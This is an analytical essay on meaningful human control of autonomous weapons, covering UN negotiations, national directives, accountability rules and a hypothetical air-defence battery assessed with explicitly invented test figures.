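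The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers rapid production, adaptation and cost but doesn't mention human judgment. The omission proves little, because mission statements are short and Directive 3000.09 would still apply. A single headquarters could even help, since someone would clearly be responsible for the record of how each weapon behaves when jammed. The risk is that officers whose success depends on fielding weapons quickly would also decide whether human control of those weapons is adequate. Vincent doesn't report who would make that decision.

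Britain told the UN meetings that any text must be legally and operationally sound, and that the next mandate should have broad support. It welcomed the September report without committing to a treaty. Its domestic directive, JSP 936, already requires a new review of control and accountability whenever the context of use changes. That is closer to what is needed when a battery moves from peace to war than anything participants described in the UN report.

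### Does "context-appropriate" let control shrink?

Although the UN text may no longer include the adjective, the dispute over it continues because the American directive still uses "appropriate" and any general standard raises the same question.

One argument for flexible rules is that different weapons need different supervision. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water doesn't need the same supervision as a drone that searches for lorries near a village. A fixed rule strict enough for the drone, such as requiring a person to approve every shot, would leave the ship undefended in a large attack, while one loose enough for the ship would be too weak near the village. Rigid rules can also produce nominal control, as when a tired operator presses "approve" every few seconds so that the log shows a human decision. Türkiye's objection to constant direct control makes sense here,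 since people can limit a weapon in advance as well as while it acts.

Critics can accept all of this. Their strongest point is that the conditions that make control difficult often make mistakes more likely too. Jamming cuts off the operator and also hides a change of orders. A mass attack shortens the time for each decision and fills the screen with contacts. If "appropriate" means whatever control is practical at that moment, the standard gets lower as the situation gets more dangerous, and a commander can meet it by doing what he would have done anyway. The word also leaves the judgment to the force that benefits from having less control. Campaigners saw the change of vocabulary as a retreat, and one side event at the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

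Defenders of flexibility answer that humanitarian law sets a minimum standard. Attackers must still distinguish between civilians and military targets, and expected civilian harm must not be excessive, however bad the link is. A commander who can't meet those duties must not attack.

That answer is right about the minimum requirement but incomplete. The law also requires precautions, but generally only feasible ones, which the convention's protocol on mines defines as those practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. So the part of the law that deals most directly with checking a target depends on context, just as "appropriate" does.

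Much of the disagreement comes from using "context" to mean two different things. Some features of a context reduce the danger to people, such as having no civilians nearby, a target that looks like nothing else, or a short mission. These are good reasons to accept less live control. Others, such as jamming, haste or a shortage of operators, make control harder to provide without making anyone safer, so they are not good reasons to accept less of it.

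Suppose the hypothetical battery's crew needs thirty seconds to tell an airliner from a missile, but the automatic setting allows only fifteen. Under the loose reading, fifteen seconds is appropriate because the software allows no more. Under the strict reading, fifteen seconds is too short, so the battery may not fire automatically at anything that could be an airliner.

Defenders of automatic fire can reasonably argue that waiting also kills people in a missile attack, and that those in the town can't be told to accept the loss for the sake of a principle. The assessment should include that danger, but the danger justifies automatic fire only at contacts that look like missiles, not at everything that hasn't been identified as friendly.

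A standard can be flexible and still contain numbers. The convention's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, requires that at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work after 120 days. States agreed on these limits even though a mine is a crude machine that nobody supervises. An instrument on autonomous weapons could, for instance, set a maximum time without contact that varies with the type of target and the number of civilians nearby.

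States would need examples to set such numbers. During the September session, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran four workshops in which delegates worked through legal questions in realistic scenarios. Adding a jammed communications link or a change of orders halfway through each scenario would show whether delegates who agree on wording also agree on how it applies to a particular case.

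### Who is responsible for a decision made beforehand

Under the December draft, responsibility can't pass to a machine. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, and states must ensure individual accountability, including by using these weapons under a responsible chain of command. This is hard to apply after an attack that no one person decided on, though almost nobody objects to it in principle.

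A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it is responsible for the charter flight that the battery destroyed on Friday, whatever part the software played. It is much less clear whether any individual is responsible. Headquarters authorised weapons free but didn't tell the crew to use automatic fire. The crew chose the automatic setting but didn't know that the radar damage was making aircraft look like missiles. The engineers built the setting as the specification required. A conviction for a war crime usually needs proof of intent or knowledge, and none of these people meant to hit an airliner or knew that they would.

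Those who favour prior control reply that military justice punishes neglect of duty as well as war crimes. An officer who lays a minefield can't choose who will step on it, but he can be punished for failing to record or mark it. By the same reasoning, an officer who leaves a battery on automatic fire without checking for civil flights has neglected a duty he could have carried out. This argument works well when one person clearly had the duty, but badly when the problem lies in a combination of settings and orders that each person was entitled to assume somebody else had checked.

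France told the preparatory meeting that accountability still needed practical rules, and Mexico wanted a stronger text on it. A modest rule would close most of the gap. One named officer would sign for each combination of conditions in which the battery may fire by itself, and the signature would be valid only for the weapons control status in force when he signed. If headquarters changed the status from weapons tight to weapons free, automatic fire would stop until he signed again. On Friday, an officer would have had to either sign for "automatic fire, weapons free, no link" and explain why, or refuse and prevent the launch.

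A rule that holds one officer responsible could make him a scapegoat for a bad design. He would need the power to refuse and enough test results to make an informed choice. If his superiors gave him neither, they should be held responsible instead.

### The invented battery, judged in two configurations

Changing one condition at a time shows where the verdict changes. In this case, the battery is in open combat with its radar undamaged, civil aircraft nearby and its wartime setting on. While the link works, the crew must approve each shot. When the link fails, the software fires after fifteen seconds unless the crew stops it.

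The assessor sets a pass mark for each of the six dimensions, then tests crews in both configurations. The results here are invented.

| Dimension | Pass mark | Connected, weapons tight | Jammed, weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The crew can wait, warn, ask for help or fire | All four are available: pass | The crew can't ask for help, and waiting means pressing stop: fail |
| Ability to influence the system | A new order takes effect within a minute | It does: pass | The crew can stop a launch, but no new order arrives: fail |
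| Time | Crews prevent 90 of 100 wrongful launches | 99: pass | 90: bare pass |
| Understanding of the situation | The crew knows every civil flight due | Headquarters keeps the list current: pass | The list is wrong after 40 minutes: pass, then fail |
| Understanding of the system | Crews name the mode, link status and faults 95 times in 100 | 97: pass | 96: pass |
| Ability to predict | Crews foresee the next action 90 times in 100 | 96: pass | 82, because some expect a request for approval: fail |

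Control is sufficient in the first configuration and insufficient in the second. The assessor should not average the scores, because strength in one dimension doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a crew may understand its equipment perfectly and still be unable to learn that headquarters has cancelled its weapons-free status.

The table doesn't show whether the jamming or the order caused the wrongful launches. To find out, the assessor has to change one at a time and count wrongful launches. Suppose 10,000 innocent aircraft pass the battery. The software labels 10 of them hostile and leaves another 50 unidentified. Under weapons tight, only the 10 can lead to a launch, but under weapons free, all 60 can. A crew that can telephone headquarters wrongly approves 1 in 100 of these cases. A crew that has to approve each shot without that help wrongly approves 3 in 100, and a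 crew facing the countdown fails to stop 10 in 100.

| Wrongful launches per 10,000 innocent aircraft | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, crew approves each shot | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Jammed, crew approves each shot | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Jammed, automatic after fifteen seconds | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The worst case is sixty times as dangerous as the best. The order accounts for a factor of six, and the lost link, which triggers a countdown, accounts for a factor of ten.

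Suppose the commander and the civil aviation authority have agreed on a limit of fewer than one wrongful launch per 10,000 aircraft. While the link works, the battery meets that limit under both weapons tight and weapons free. If the link is jammed but the crew still approves each shot, the battery passes under weapons tight and fails under weapons free. If jamming starts the countdown, it fails under both, though narrowly under weapons tight. The enemy controls the jamming, but the force chose to use the countdown, and without it the battery would still pass under weapons tight when jammed.

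The figures count only wrongful launches. A crew that approves each shot may also let missiles through during a salvo, and the assessor needs a second table for that error. Limiting automatic fire to fast, low contacts would help with both errors. If only one innocent aircraft in 10,000 fits that description, the countdown produces 1 × 0.10 = 0.1 wrongful launches under either status, well within the limit. The jammed crew would approve each shot at any other contact under weapons tight, which adds at most 0.3 wrongful launches.

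Whether the second configuration is acceptable depends on which official standard is applied. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander could argue that he had judged automatic fire under weapons free to be appropriate in a war. The December draft's limits on types of target would be harder to satisfy, because "anything not identified as friendly" hardly describes a type of target. The Red Cross's proposal would rule the configuration out because an unidentified aircraft, unlike a cruise missile, may not be a military objective by nature.

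An assessor's verdict is useful during a battle only if the battery can apply it without asking anyone. The approval should state that if the link to headquarters fails, the system may fire automatically only at fast, low missiles, the crew must approve all other fire, and the battery must stay at weapons tight until the link is restored.
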